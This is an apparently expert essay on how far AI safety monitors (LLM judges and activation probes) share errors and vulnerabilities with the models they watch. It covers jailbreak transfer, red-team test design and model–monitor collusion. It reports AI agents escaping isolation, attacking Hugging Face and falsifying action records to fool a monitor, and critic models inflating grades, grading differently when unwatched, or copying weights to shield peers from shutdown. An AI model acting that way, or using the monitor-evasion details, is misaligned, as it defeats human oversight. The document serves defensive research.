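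Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli estimates how many independent votes $k$ judges are worth as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is their average correlation. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) got about two votes from a panel of 32.

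Most of these tasks had nothing to do with safety, and the error rates were much higher than 5%. Kohli's judges disagreed with the majority of human annotators on 28% to 36% of items. The annotators often disagreed among themselves too, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

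In Jha's test, which was closer to real monitoring, 24 models from nine lineages looked for backdoors in code. Models from the same lineage agreed slightly more than models from different lineages, but the difference could have been due to chance. Pairing a monitor with one from a different lineage didn't improve detection. Good monitors agreed more than bad ones, partly because they found the same backdoors, so low agreement can be a sign that one monitor is poor.

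Unrelated weights seem to buy only a modest reduction in accidental shared errors.

### A probe and two external classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of its size. They tested all three on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get the model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other. This seems at first to contradict the case against sharing, because the probe was the only one of the three that used the monitored model's own activations.

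The result is less surprising if we distinguish a monitor's overlap with the model from its overlap with other monitors. The two external classifiers are separate from the monitored model but similar to each other. Both are language models from the same company that were trained on the same kind of data and read text. The probe was trained on similar data, but it read activations and used a much simpler classifier, so different attacks may have been hard for it to detect.

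Cunningham and colleagues also averaged the scores of pairs of monitors. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and they beat the pair of external classifiers. This is better evidence than the correlation, because a monitor that disagreed at random would be unlikely to help so much. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the test set, which inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. They later built their production system around this combination.

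The Spearman correlation is a weak measure of joint misses because it compares how two monitors rank all the attacks, including those that both catch easily. Two monitors that each catch 990 of 1,000 attacks could rank those 990 in unrelated orders, and so have a low correlation, while missing the same ten. Measuring joint misses requires counting the attacks that both monitors miss at the thresholds in use.

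The experiment also can't separate the effect of reading activations from the effect of using the monitored model's weights, because it had no probe on a different model and no judge from another company. It didn't measure whether the probe tended to miss the attacks that the model failed to refuse. Different kinds of monitors can make some of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between ordinary language models and a different kind of model used for the same scoring.

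### Measuring overlap on your own data

An operator can measure overlap with recorded harmful exchanges and a few simple counts:

1. **Use the same cases throughout.** Run every monitor on identical exchanges, and record whether the monitored model complied or refused. If an attacker has adapted a different prompt to each monitor, the results show which harms are reachable, but they don't give $r$.
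2. **Fix the thresholds first.** Set them on separate harmless traffic. If the system will act when either monitor flags an exchange, count the false alarms of the two together, and compare the pair with a single monitor allowed that many false alarms.
3. **Count the four outcomes.** Let $a$ be the number of harmful cases both monitors miss, $b$ the number only the first misses, $c$ the number only the second misses, and $d$ the number both catch. Then
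$$r = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$
With 1,000 cases and counts of 17, 33, 33 and 917, each monitor misses 5% and $r$ is 0.31.
4. **Repeat the count for the model.** Put the model in the place of one monitor and count compliance as a miss. Then check separately how many of the harmful replies the model actually gave were missed by both monitors.
5. **Split the results by type of attack.** If the correlation mostly disappears within each type, the monitors probably share hard cases more than a particular flaw. The joint misses are just as harmful either way.
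6. **Have people check every joint miss.** When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same reply to their automated grader twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. That is more than the joint miss rate an operator may be trying to measure.

With three or more monitors, the operator should directly count how often all of them miss the same attack, because, as Chen proves, pairwise correlations don't determine this. Suppose there are four equally common types of attack. All three monitors miss the first type, and each of the other types gets past a different one of the three. Every monitor misses half the attacks and every pair has a correlation of zero, but 25% of attacks get past all three. If we turn every miss into a catch and every catch into a miss, the miss rates and correlations stay the same, but no attack gets past all three.

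The sample must contain many joint misses. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items, but the judges in that study were wrong on about a third of them. The next table assumes that each monitor misses exactly 5% of harmful cases and that the true $r$ is about 0.3.

| Harmful cases | Joint misses found | 95% interval for the joint miss rate | Matching range for $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 0.3% to 4.3% | 0.01 to 0.86 |
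| 1,000 | 17 | 1.0% to 2.7% | 0.16 to 0.52 |
| 5,000 | 84 | 1.3% to 2.1% | 0.23 to 0.38 |

Two hundred cases are too few to distinguish near-independence from almost complete overlap. A thousand is a reasonable minimum at these miss rates, if the cases are really different. A thousand rewordings of twenty attacks contain much less information, so an operator with many variants should calculate the interval by resampling whole groups of related attacks.

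As a rule of thumb, estimating the joint miss rate to within 50% takes about 16 joint misses. If the true rate is 0.25%, finding that many requires about 6,400 harmful cases. If two monitors each miss only 0.1% of harmful cases and their misses are independent, it requires about 16 million. Butler and Finelli of NASA found the same limit for software. They concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, no practical experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently.

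## Testing whether an attack on the model carries over to the monitor

Overlap on recorded exchanges doesn't show how well a monitor will work against an attacker who searches for inputs that get past both the monitor and the model. That search differs depending on whether the monitor shares the model's weights.

### What the attacker has to achieve

An attack on a model monitored by a judge succeeds only if the same exchange gets a harmful reply from the model and is missed by the judge, which is a second network. If an attempt gets a harmful reply with probability $c$, and the judge misses such an exchange with probability $m$, the attempt succeeds with probability $cm$. When $c$ and $m are both 10%, the attempt has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of at least one success, so the judge increases the number of attempts an attacker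 is likely to need but does not make attacks impossible.

The relevant $m$ is the judge's miss rate on attacks that have already worked on the model. Sharing a base could raise it, because the judge and the model would probably recognise harm in similar ways, and wording that hides the harm from one may hide it from the other. In the worst case, $m$ is 1 and the judge catches none of these attacks. But the judge rates the exchange rather than deciding whether to answer, and wording that gets a model to answer won't necessarily get it to rate the result as harmless.

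The operator can also show the judge only the model's reply, so that the attacker's text doesn't reach it unless the model repeats that text. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, set up the judge of their model's replies this way for that reason. However, such a judge lacks the context of the request.

To get past a probe, an attack has to make the same forward pass produce both the harmful reply and harmless-looking activations. This may be possible even though the model has to understand a request to fulfil it, because a linear probe on 8,192 activations measures them along only one direction, $w$. Changes in the 8,191 directions perpendicular to $w$ don't affect the score. Training picks a $w$ that separates harmful examples from harmless ones, but doesn't guarantee that the model needs that direction to write a harmful answer. If the model doesn't need it, an input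 may get both the answer and a low score.

### What predicts attack transfer between models

In 2023, researchers found that attacks developed on open-weight models also worked on closed ones such as ChatGPT and Claude (recounted in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). Later work on why this happens is the best available evidence on whether it matters which model a monitor is derived from. But nearly all of it measures whether a second model also complies with the attack, not whether that model would rate the exchange as safe.

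*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested 33 jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models. Transfer depended on how well the attack worked on the original model and on how similarly the two models represented harmless prompts internally. Attacks in ordinary language transferred far more often than attacks in cipher.

Similar models might share vulnerabilities for some other reason, such as similar safety training, so the researchers changed the similarity directly by fine-tuning one model on another's answers to harmless questions. The largest change was between a Qwen 2.5 model and a Gemma 2 model, whose similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, attacks that worked on the fine-tuned model then transferred more often to the model it had learned from.

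An attacker can therefore build a better practice model by training it on a closed model's harmless answers. The closed model's refusals don't prevent the attacker from collecting those answers. Similarly, a judge trained to imitate the monitored model might pick up some of its vulnerabilities even if the two share no weights.

The clearest evidence on lineage comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 75 small base models, three for each of 25 sets of training data, and safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders. They collected 20 responses from each of the resulting 150 models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

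| What the two models share | Correlation of which prompts work | Reliable prompts that stay reliable | Success of the strongest prompts, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| The same data, but separate base models | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A prompt counts as reliable if it works on a model at least 90% of the time. The last column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on the first model.

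Sharing a base model mattered much more than sharing training data. Even two training runs with the same starting weights and data order produced models that correlated at only 0.844, because small differences in computation made the runs diverge. A judge that the same company trained separately may therefore be almost as different from the monitored model, in this respect, as one trained on other data. An operator who wants to avoid shared vulnerabilities needs to know whether the two models share a base model, as well as who made them.

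The last column is less encouraging, because the strongest attacks on one model worked about 92% as often on a model with a different base and different data. Changing the base model made it harder to predict which attack would work best, but most of the strong attacks still worked. The best of 91 attack templates stayed the best in 67% of pairs with the same base and 27% of pairs that shared only their data. The models had at most a billion parameters and all had the same architecture and type of safety training, so the difference between truly unrelated models could be larger.

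Results on larger models are harder to interpret. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), an attack system trained against Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 64% of the time on Qwen2.5-72B, 45% on Llama 3.1 8B and 43% on gpt-oss-20b. The higher rate on Qwen2.5-72B may reflect its shared lineage with the 7B model, or it may be easier to attack in general. *SoK* (2026) found that several kinds of attack succeeded more often on other models than on the one they were developed against. A weak monitor from an unrelated family could therefore be worse than a robust one from the same family.

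Closed models seem to be harder to attack. *JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks developed on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, much less often than on several open models. But Claude's service may have filters of its own, so the low rate may not reflect the model's resistance alone.

### How much private fine-tuning protects

A host that fine-tunes a public model into a private judge hopes that attacks on the public model won't work on the judge. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested how far fine-tuned models inherit vulnerabilities, using eight public models and five fine-tuned descendants of each. Attacks developed on a public model transferred best to its own descendants.

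One standard attack, when developed on the public ancestor, succeeded against the descendant between a third and just over half as often as when it was developed on the descendant itself. An attack designed to carry over from ancestor to descendant succeeded 63% to 89% of the time, depending on the ancestor, without access to the descendant. The descendants were fine-tuned for tasks such as mathematics and programming, and training a model to classify harm might change its vulnerabilities more. Still, an operator shouldn't assume without testing that fine-tuning has removed them.

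### Why knowledge of one model's activations travels badly

Gupta and colleagues distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its activations. Suppose two networks compute exactly the same output, but arrange their activations differently:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the first network's list of activations and $Q$ is an invertible matrix that relates the two arrangements. Any change to the input $x$ affects both outputs equally. But adding $\delta$ directly to the activations changes the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. If $Q$ is a random rotation of $H$ activations and $\delta$ is the most damaging change of its size for the first network, the ratio of the second effect to the first has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$, or about 1% for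 8,192 activations.

In experiments, attacks that bypassed the text and altered a language model's internal inputs mostly failed on other models, except where the models' representations were closely aligned.

Knowing which direction a probe reads in one model is of little use against a different model, but this gives the probe only limited protection. Users send text, and text that lowers one probe's score may also lower another's. Someone who has downloaded the monitored model also already has access to the activations the probe reads.

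### How probes and judges hold up against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker tailors the attack to the defence. *Activation Monitoring* found early on that probes withstand attacks better than text classifiers, but results since 2024 have been more mixed.

*Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) notes that an attacker with full access to the weights can reliably hide unsafe activations from a probe, but it also shows that finding a probe's failures can take much less access. An ordinary language model, given only the probe's responses, proposed inputs that exposed consistent mistakes, such as false alarms on cheap purchases described in legal boilerplate. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typing errors can disturb a probe that reads only one token position. Users make such errors by accident, without access to the weights or the probe's responses.

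*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test of a new probe, run by the researchers who designed it. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack from two adaptive strategies. When attacks were chosen for their low probe scores, it caught only 65% of them, and 30% succeeded. On a Mistral model, the corresponding probe caught none of the adaptive attacks.

In their work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues tested probes and judges on the same attacks. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite requests for help with cyberattacks and checked that the monitored model's replies were still harmful. The table compares miss rates on these rewritten requests with those on plain requests and on already public jailbreaks.

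| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 11.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Preferred probe (maximum of rolling means) | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Similar probe, using the highest token scores | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
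| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |

Flash, the judge with the same weights as the monitored model, missed the fewest rewritten attacks. So an attack that gets a harmful reply from a model often fails to fool the same weights in a fresh context. But Flash also raised more false alarms, flagging 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 7% each for Pro and the preferred probe. The test didn't include a judge unrelated to the monitored model.

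The two similar probes differed by almost 20 percentage points on rewritten attacks, so the pooling rule can matter more than the choice between a probe and a judge. Part of that difference may again come from strictness, because the better probe also flagged 13% of the harmless security questions. Kramár and colleagues concluded that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

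Their attacker was also fairly weak. They gave it ten rounds of feedback on whether each attempt had passed the monitor and produced a harmful reply, but this worked no better than repeating the first attempt independently. Optimising the attacker's instructions raised its success on a single attempt from 20% to 26%. A more skilled attacker would probably have done better.

Attacks can still get past a monitor built on an unrelated model. In *STACK*, monitors built on Gemma 2 guarded a Qwen3 model. Standard attacks never succeeded on the most dangerous requests, but attacks developed against each component in turn succeeded 71% of the time, and attacks developed without access to the target system succeeded 33% of the time.

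### Why a fixed set of old attacks overstates safety

Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and 42.5% of rewritten attacks. An operator who compared the monitors only on known jailbreaks would have thought this probe the most robust, but it missed a larger share of the rewritten attacks than any other monitor in the table.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern across 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In a separate competition with over 500 participants, people beat every defence they faced, while a fixed set of attacks beat none. The defences included protective instructions and retrained models, so these figures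 aren't miss rates for monitors, but testing a monitor without adapted attacks would overstate its reliability in the same way.

Old attacks are easy to catch partly because defenders have seen them. They may be in the monitor's training data, or its developer may have adjusted the monitor until it caught them. They are also often attacks that worked on another model. Chang and colleagues' results on attack templates show that the best attack on one model is often not the best on another, so a borrowed set may leave out the attacks that matter most. A fixed set is still useful for checking whether an update has broken something that used to work.

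### A test of carry-over

A defender can find out how much an attack on the model helps against the monitor by having testers develop three sets of attacks for the same harmful requests:

- **Against the model alone.** The monitor is off while the testers work. Among attacks that get a harmful reply, the defender measures the share that the monitor misses and compares it with the monitor's miss rate on the same requests in plain wording. The increase is the carry-over.
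- **Against the monitor alone.** The testers look for harmful requests that the monitor passes, and the defender then measures how often the model gives a harmful reply. A low rate means that disguises good enough for the monitor tend to spoil the request.
- **Against both together.** An attempt succeeds only if the monitor passes it and the reply is harmful. This is the figure to use when deciding whether the system is safe enough.

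The carry-over alone doesn't show that lineage is to blame, because a strong attack may fool any judge. To separate the two, the defender needs models from two lineages, $A$ and $B$, and a judge from each. If $m_{ij}$ is the miss rate of the judge from lineage $j$ on attacks developed against the model from lineage $i$, the effect of shared lineage is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(m_{AA} + m_{BB} - m_{AB} - m_{BA}\big).$$

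Suppose the two judges miss 40% and 35% of attacks on their own relatives, and 25% and 30% of attacks on the other model. The effect of relatedness is the difference between the average miss rates, 37.5% and 27.5%, or 10 percentage points. Comparing the averages cancels out any constant difference between the two judges or between the two sets of attacks. Both judges should have the same false positive rate, or the results will partly measure how strict they are.

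If the monitor is a probe, the defender can train several probes on different examples and test whether attacks developed against one also get past the others. This would show whether a user of an open-weight model could use a substitute probe to develop attacks that work on the real one, and whether retraining the real probe would make old attacks fail.

Each set of attacks needs a separate result for each level of access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the weights, those who see scores and those who see only final outputs. *STACK* adds how far an attacker can probe the components separately. Together they suggest these levels:

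1. The testers see only the system's replies and refusals.
2. They can also tell whether the model or the monitor blocked an attempt.
3. They can query the monitor by itself and see its scores.
4. They have the weights of the monitored model, or of the monitor's public ancestor, to practise on.
5. They have all the weights, including the trained monitor.

If success rises sharply between the first two levels, the operator has a cheap remedy, which is to make all refusals look the same.

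Results should also state how many attempts the testers had. A 20% success rate could mean that every request works one time in five, or that a fifth of requests always work and the rest never do. After ten independent attempts per request, the first system would give a harmful answer to 89% of requests and the second still to only 20%. Kramár and colleagues handled this by calculating each request's chance of success separately. If $M$ of $N$ first attempts at a request succeed, its estimated chance of at least one success in $T$ independent attempts is

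$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{M}{N}\right)^{T},$$

and the defender can average this over all requests.

The test should also include harmless requests written in the same style as the attacks. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, one probe stopped every attack of a certain kind, but it also stopped every harmless conversation that began the same way, because it detected the style rather than the harm.

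If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. That limit applies only to attackers who use the same methods and have the same access as the testers.

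## Judging the risk that the model and its monitor collude

*Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) defines collusion strictly as a monitor recognising a misbehaviour and reporting it as acceptable so that it escapes oversight. A judge that overlooks a backdoor in some code, or notices it but underestimates the danger, isn't colluding by this definition.

The distinction between error and collusion matters because a more capable monitor makes fewer errors but, if it colludes, is also better at choosing which cases to hide.

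### What collusion requires

- **A motive.** The judge has some reason to let the misbehaviour pass, such as an aim it shares with the monitored model or a tendency to protect other models.
- **Recognition.** The judge can tell which exchanges to cover for. Otherwise it would have to pass misbehaviour indiscriminately, and ordinary tests would expose it.
- **A shared understanding.** The monitored model has grounds to expect a pass. These could come from a signal, such as wording that the judge treats as a cue, or from both models reasoning their way to the same plan separately.

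The model and its monitor need a shared understanding only if the model would hold back when it expects to be caught. If it misbehaves regardless, the monitor can cover for it without any coordination. *Model Organisms of Collusion* trained one set of weights both to commit five kinds of misbehaviour and to excuse them when acting as the monitor, and the monitor excused them without needing a signal.

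For a model that does weigh the risk, suppose that getting away with an act is worth $B$ and getting caught costs $C$. If the model expects the judge to pass the act with probability $p$, misbehaving pays when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If the penalty for getting caught is nine times the gain from success, attempting to collude is worthwhile for the model only when it assigns a probability above 90% to the monitor cooperating. Anything that makes the monitor easier for the model to predict therefore increases the risk of collusion.

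### How identical weights affect the risk

Identical weights make a shared motive far more likely. Suppose 5% of models had some harmful aim in their weights, independently of one another. If the monitored model had that aim, the chance that an unrelated judge also had it would still be 5%, but the chance that a copy had it would be close to 100%.

However, a motive can also come from the situation. An agent may cheat because its task is impossible, but a copy that reviews the transcript doesn't have to complete that task. Even an aim in the weights may be inactive when the model acts as a judge. Hollinsworth and colleagues' model favoured one cloud provider, but that aim seemed inactive when it discussed the provider with free-plan users.

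Identical weights also help a monitor recognize the model's output, since text from a model's own family is more predictable to it. A model that FAR.AI trained to collude picked out its own transcripts without any label. The model can also easily predict a copy's verdict, so the two can collude without exchanging messages.

The operator can make that prediction less reliable by varying the judge. If the operator chooses at random between a copy that always colludes and an unrelated judge that misses 20% of such acts, $p$ is only 0.6, which is too low for the model that needs to be 90% sure.

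Using a judge from another developer weakens all three conditions but doesn't remove them. Developers use similar data and training methods, so their models could acquire similar aims. A judge inclined to protect any AI doesn't need to recognise the monitored model as related to it. The monitored model can still roughly predict the judge's verdict.

### Why a probe can't collude

A probe is a fixed formula with no aims, so it can't deliberately protect the model. But it depends on the model's activations, and if these look the same during misbehaviour as during honest work, the probe misses the misbehaviour even without collusion.

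A probe can miss more colluding agents when they know about it, even if no one retrains the model. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up experiment on its probes in which colluding agents knew they were being monitored. The probes still ranked colluders above honest agents about as well as before, but the share of colluders they caught at a fixed threshold could fall sharply. An operator should therefore check the threshold on agents that know about the probe. Training a model against its monitor could have a larger effect.

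### Coordination in the Hugging Face incident

The best real-world evidence that AI agents cooperate in ways their developer did not intend comes from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from messages and transcripts that OpenAI provided.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some that were stuck on impossible tasks found a way to message one another through a shared software repository. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased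 research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attackers mostly wanted to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 showed a wish to help peers or the collective. Some attackers risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. This looks like loyalty, but one researcher pointed out that the attackers had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could also explain it.

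The incident also suggests that thinking alike helps similar models coordinate, but that they still need explicit conventions. Agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. Two agents apparently thought of personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. But when the second agent tried to write to a colleague's mailbox a few minutes later, the colleague didn't have one. Other agents started signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another.

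The agents believed that a model would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, and they looked for ways to fool it. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, though all the cases METR found were small tests. No such monitor existed, so none of this was collusion, and the incident can't show whether a real monitor would have helped the agents. But they seem to have treated the imagined monitor as an obstacle.

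METR's own analysis is closer to a test of a related judge, because it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private repository and had given the change a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, wrote that the first agent might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

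METR found no specific lie in Sol's analysis but could not rule out deception. It also worried that reading so many transcripts of cooperating agents might make Sol more likely to collude. A useful check would be to compare how Sol treats the 122 Sol transcripts in METR's larger dataset with how it treats the 1,074 from the research model. But OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the research model, so outsiders can't easily tell how closely the two models are related.

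### Models that protect other models

Experiments on peer preservation put a model in a position much like a judge's. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model, the critic, would protect another, the peer, from being shut down. They told the critic about its past dealings with the peer but never asked it to protect the peer.

In one scenario, the critic scored 20 of the peer's answers, and a score below a threshold meant the peer would be retired. The researchers had chosen answers that deserved to fail. In other scenarios, the critic could edit a file that controlled the shutdown, or copy the peer's weights to another server against instructions.

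The eight models tested, which included models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, all protected peers in some way. Rates of protection reached 99% in some conditions and were higher when the peer had been cooperative, but critics also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. Some critics graded accurately when they thought people were watching and inflated scores when they didn't, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

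*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated parts of the study on five of the models and mostly confirmed the direction of the effect, although its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. It also found that in 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, the model's written reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. GPT-4.1-mini classified the transcripts, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result suggests that much of the behaviour was not a simple error of judgement.

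The same researchers then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how strongly the critic protected the human and the AI. The behaviour may therefore be a general reluctance to harm a colleague rather than loyalty to AI. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) explains that the term "peer preservation" only describes the behaviour and doesn't imply genuine intent.

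These results weaken the case that an unrelated judge solves the problem, since a critic that would also protect a person doesn't need to share a model's weights to protect it. The critics knew their history with the peer and what a low score would do to it. A safety judge usually needs neither fact, so as a precaution the operator can leave both out of the judge's instructions and remove names from the transcript.

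OpenAI also tests how its models treat peers. Mowshowitz lists a test called "Don't Help Peer" among the alignment evaluations for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Such a test is most relevant to collusion if the model has to judge the peer's work, because a model might help another agent finish a task and still report that agent's sabotage.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Collusion could also begin in training, if a judge learns from data written by the model it will later monitor. This concern comes from work on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the experimental design and tests how robust the effect is.

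Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats, and asked it for its favourite animal. When teacher and student came from the same base model, the student sometimes named cats much more often than before the fine-tuning.

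They also proved a theorem that helps explain why the base matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, it moves in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it, whatever inputs are used.

The main idea fits in one line. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change in the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J$ describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes a step of size $\alpha$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about $\Delta_S = \alpha J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, and therefore

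$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \alpha\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The inputs affect $J$ and therefore the size of this product, but they can't make the product negative. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$ and the argument fails. The theorem covers only one small step and doesn't guarantee that a trait becomes strong enough to notice.

Suppose a developer asks a model to label exchanges as safe or unsafe, then fine-tunes a judge from the same base model on those labels. If the labelling model has a hidden fault, the judge could pick up some of it even if every label is correct, so checking the labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

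A plain safe-or-unsafe label, however, carries at most one bit of information, whereas three random three-digit numbers can carry about 30. The risk is probably greater if the judge also learns from the model's written explanations or exact probabilities. Having people or an unrelated model write the labels would avoid the shared base. It would also help with a more ordinary problem, because a model that labels its own kind of misbehaviour as safe can teach a judge to be lenient even if the judge has a different base.

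Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning is fragile. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

The transfer also depended on the prompt. At the best rank, a Qwen student trained by a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt (standing instructions) as in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% baseline. A fine-tuned judge normally runs with the same instructions it had in training, so the weaker transfer without a prompt is little reassurance, and a developer who uses LoRA for a judge should test it with those instructions. However, a policy of hiding another model's misbehaviour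 is very different from a fondness for wolves, and these experiments don't show that such a policy would transfer.

### Detecting collusion from several models' activations

If a colluding judge recognises the misbehaviour it approves, its activations might reveal that recognition. Rose and colleagues tested a similar idea on groups of agents. They trained a probe on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, then ran the probe on every agent and combined the scores.

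The combination is difficult because the monitor doesn't know which agents are working together. One approach considers every possible group $G$ and computes

$$\Lambda(X) = \sum_G \pi(G)\,\frac{p_G(X)}{p_0(X)},$$

where $X$ is the set of probe readings, $p_G(X)$ is how likely they are if group $G$ colludes, $p_0(X)$ is how likely they are if nobody does, and $\pi(G)$ is the weight given to each group. Five agents can form 26 groups of two or more. A model and its judge can form only one, so this part of the problem disappears. But the operator needs the activations of both, which rules out a closed judge from another company unless that company runs the probe.

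The researchers then applied the probes to blackjack games in which one agent counted cards and secretly told a teammate when to raise its bets, using a code hidden in table talk. On each of four open-weight models, the best way of combining the scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. No single method was best everywhere, so an operator who had to choose one in advance might do worse. A text judge struggled with the same games. When researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every game, honest or not, according to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*

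These agents had all been told to collude, but a judge that colluded spontaneously would not have been. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, showed how much this matters by adding agents that were told to collude but refused. The published type of probe couldn't distinguish these agents from those that colluded (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained on both kinds of agent separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text.

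Two other experiments were more encouraging. In one, agents with the same prompt chose freely whether to collude, and a probe trained on their choices had an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was removed. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 45% of collusion attempts. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned the collusive goal into the agents' weights and never mentioned collusion in the prompt. Probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995. This setup is closer to the case of a judge with a hidden aim, but Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that the probes may have detected some other effect of the fine-tuning.

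Collusion that arises without instructions seems harder to detect. Rose and colleagues also tested their probes in settings where other researchers had seen it emerge, and the probes transferred only partially. In one of these settings, the agents mentioned their coordination in 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so reading the transcripts would rarely have revealed it.

### Telling collusion from unintended leniency

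No deployed judge is known to have colluded with the model it watched. Sceptics can also explain much of the worrying evidence without collusion, because judges share blind spots with other models, prefer familiar text and tend to accept the viewpoint of whatever they read. The self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured can make a judge lenient without intent to collude.

This is a good reason not to assume that a lenient judge is colluding. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because successful collusion would go unnoticed. OpenAI's report of no scheming among its coding agents, for example, relied heavily on the monitor that would have been part of any collusion.

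To tell collusion from a blind spot, an operator has to find out whether the judge recognises the misbehaviour it passes. One way is to show it the same transcript twice, each time in a fresh context. In one, a failing verdict will stop the agent or lead to the model's withdrawal. In the other, the judge only has to list faults for a training exercise. A judge with a blind spot should miss the fault both times. If the judge describes the fault in the exercise but passes the transcript when the verdict has consequences, collusion becomes a serious possibility.

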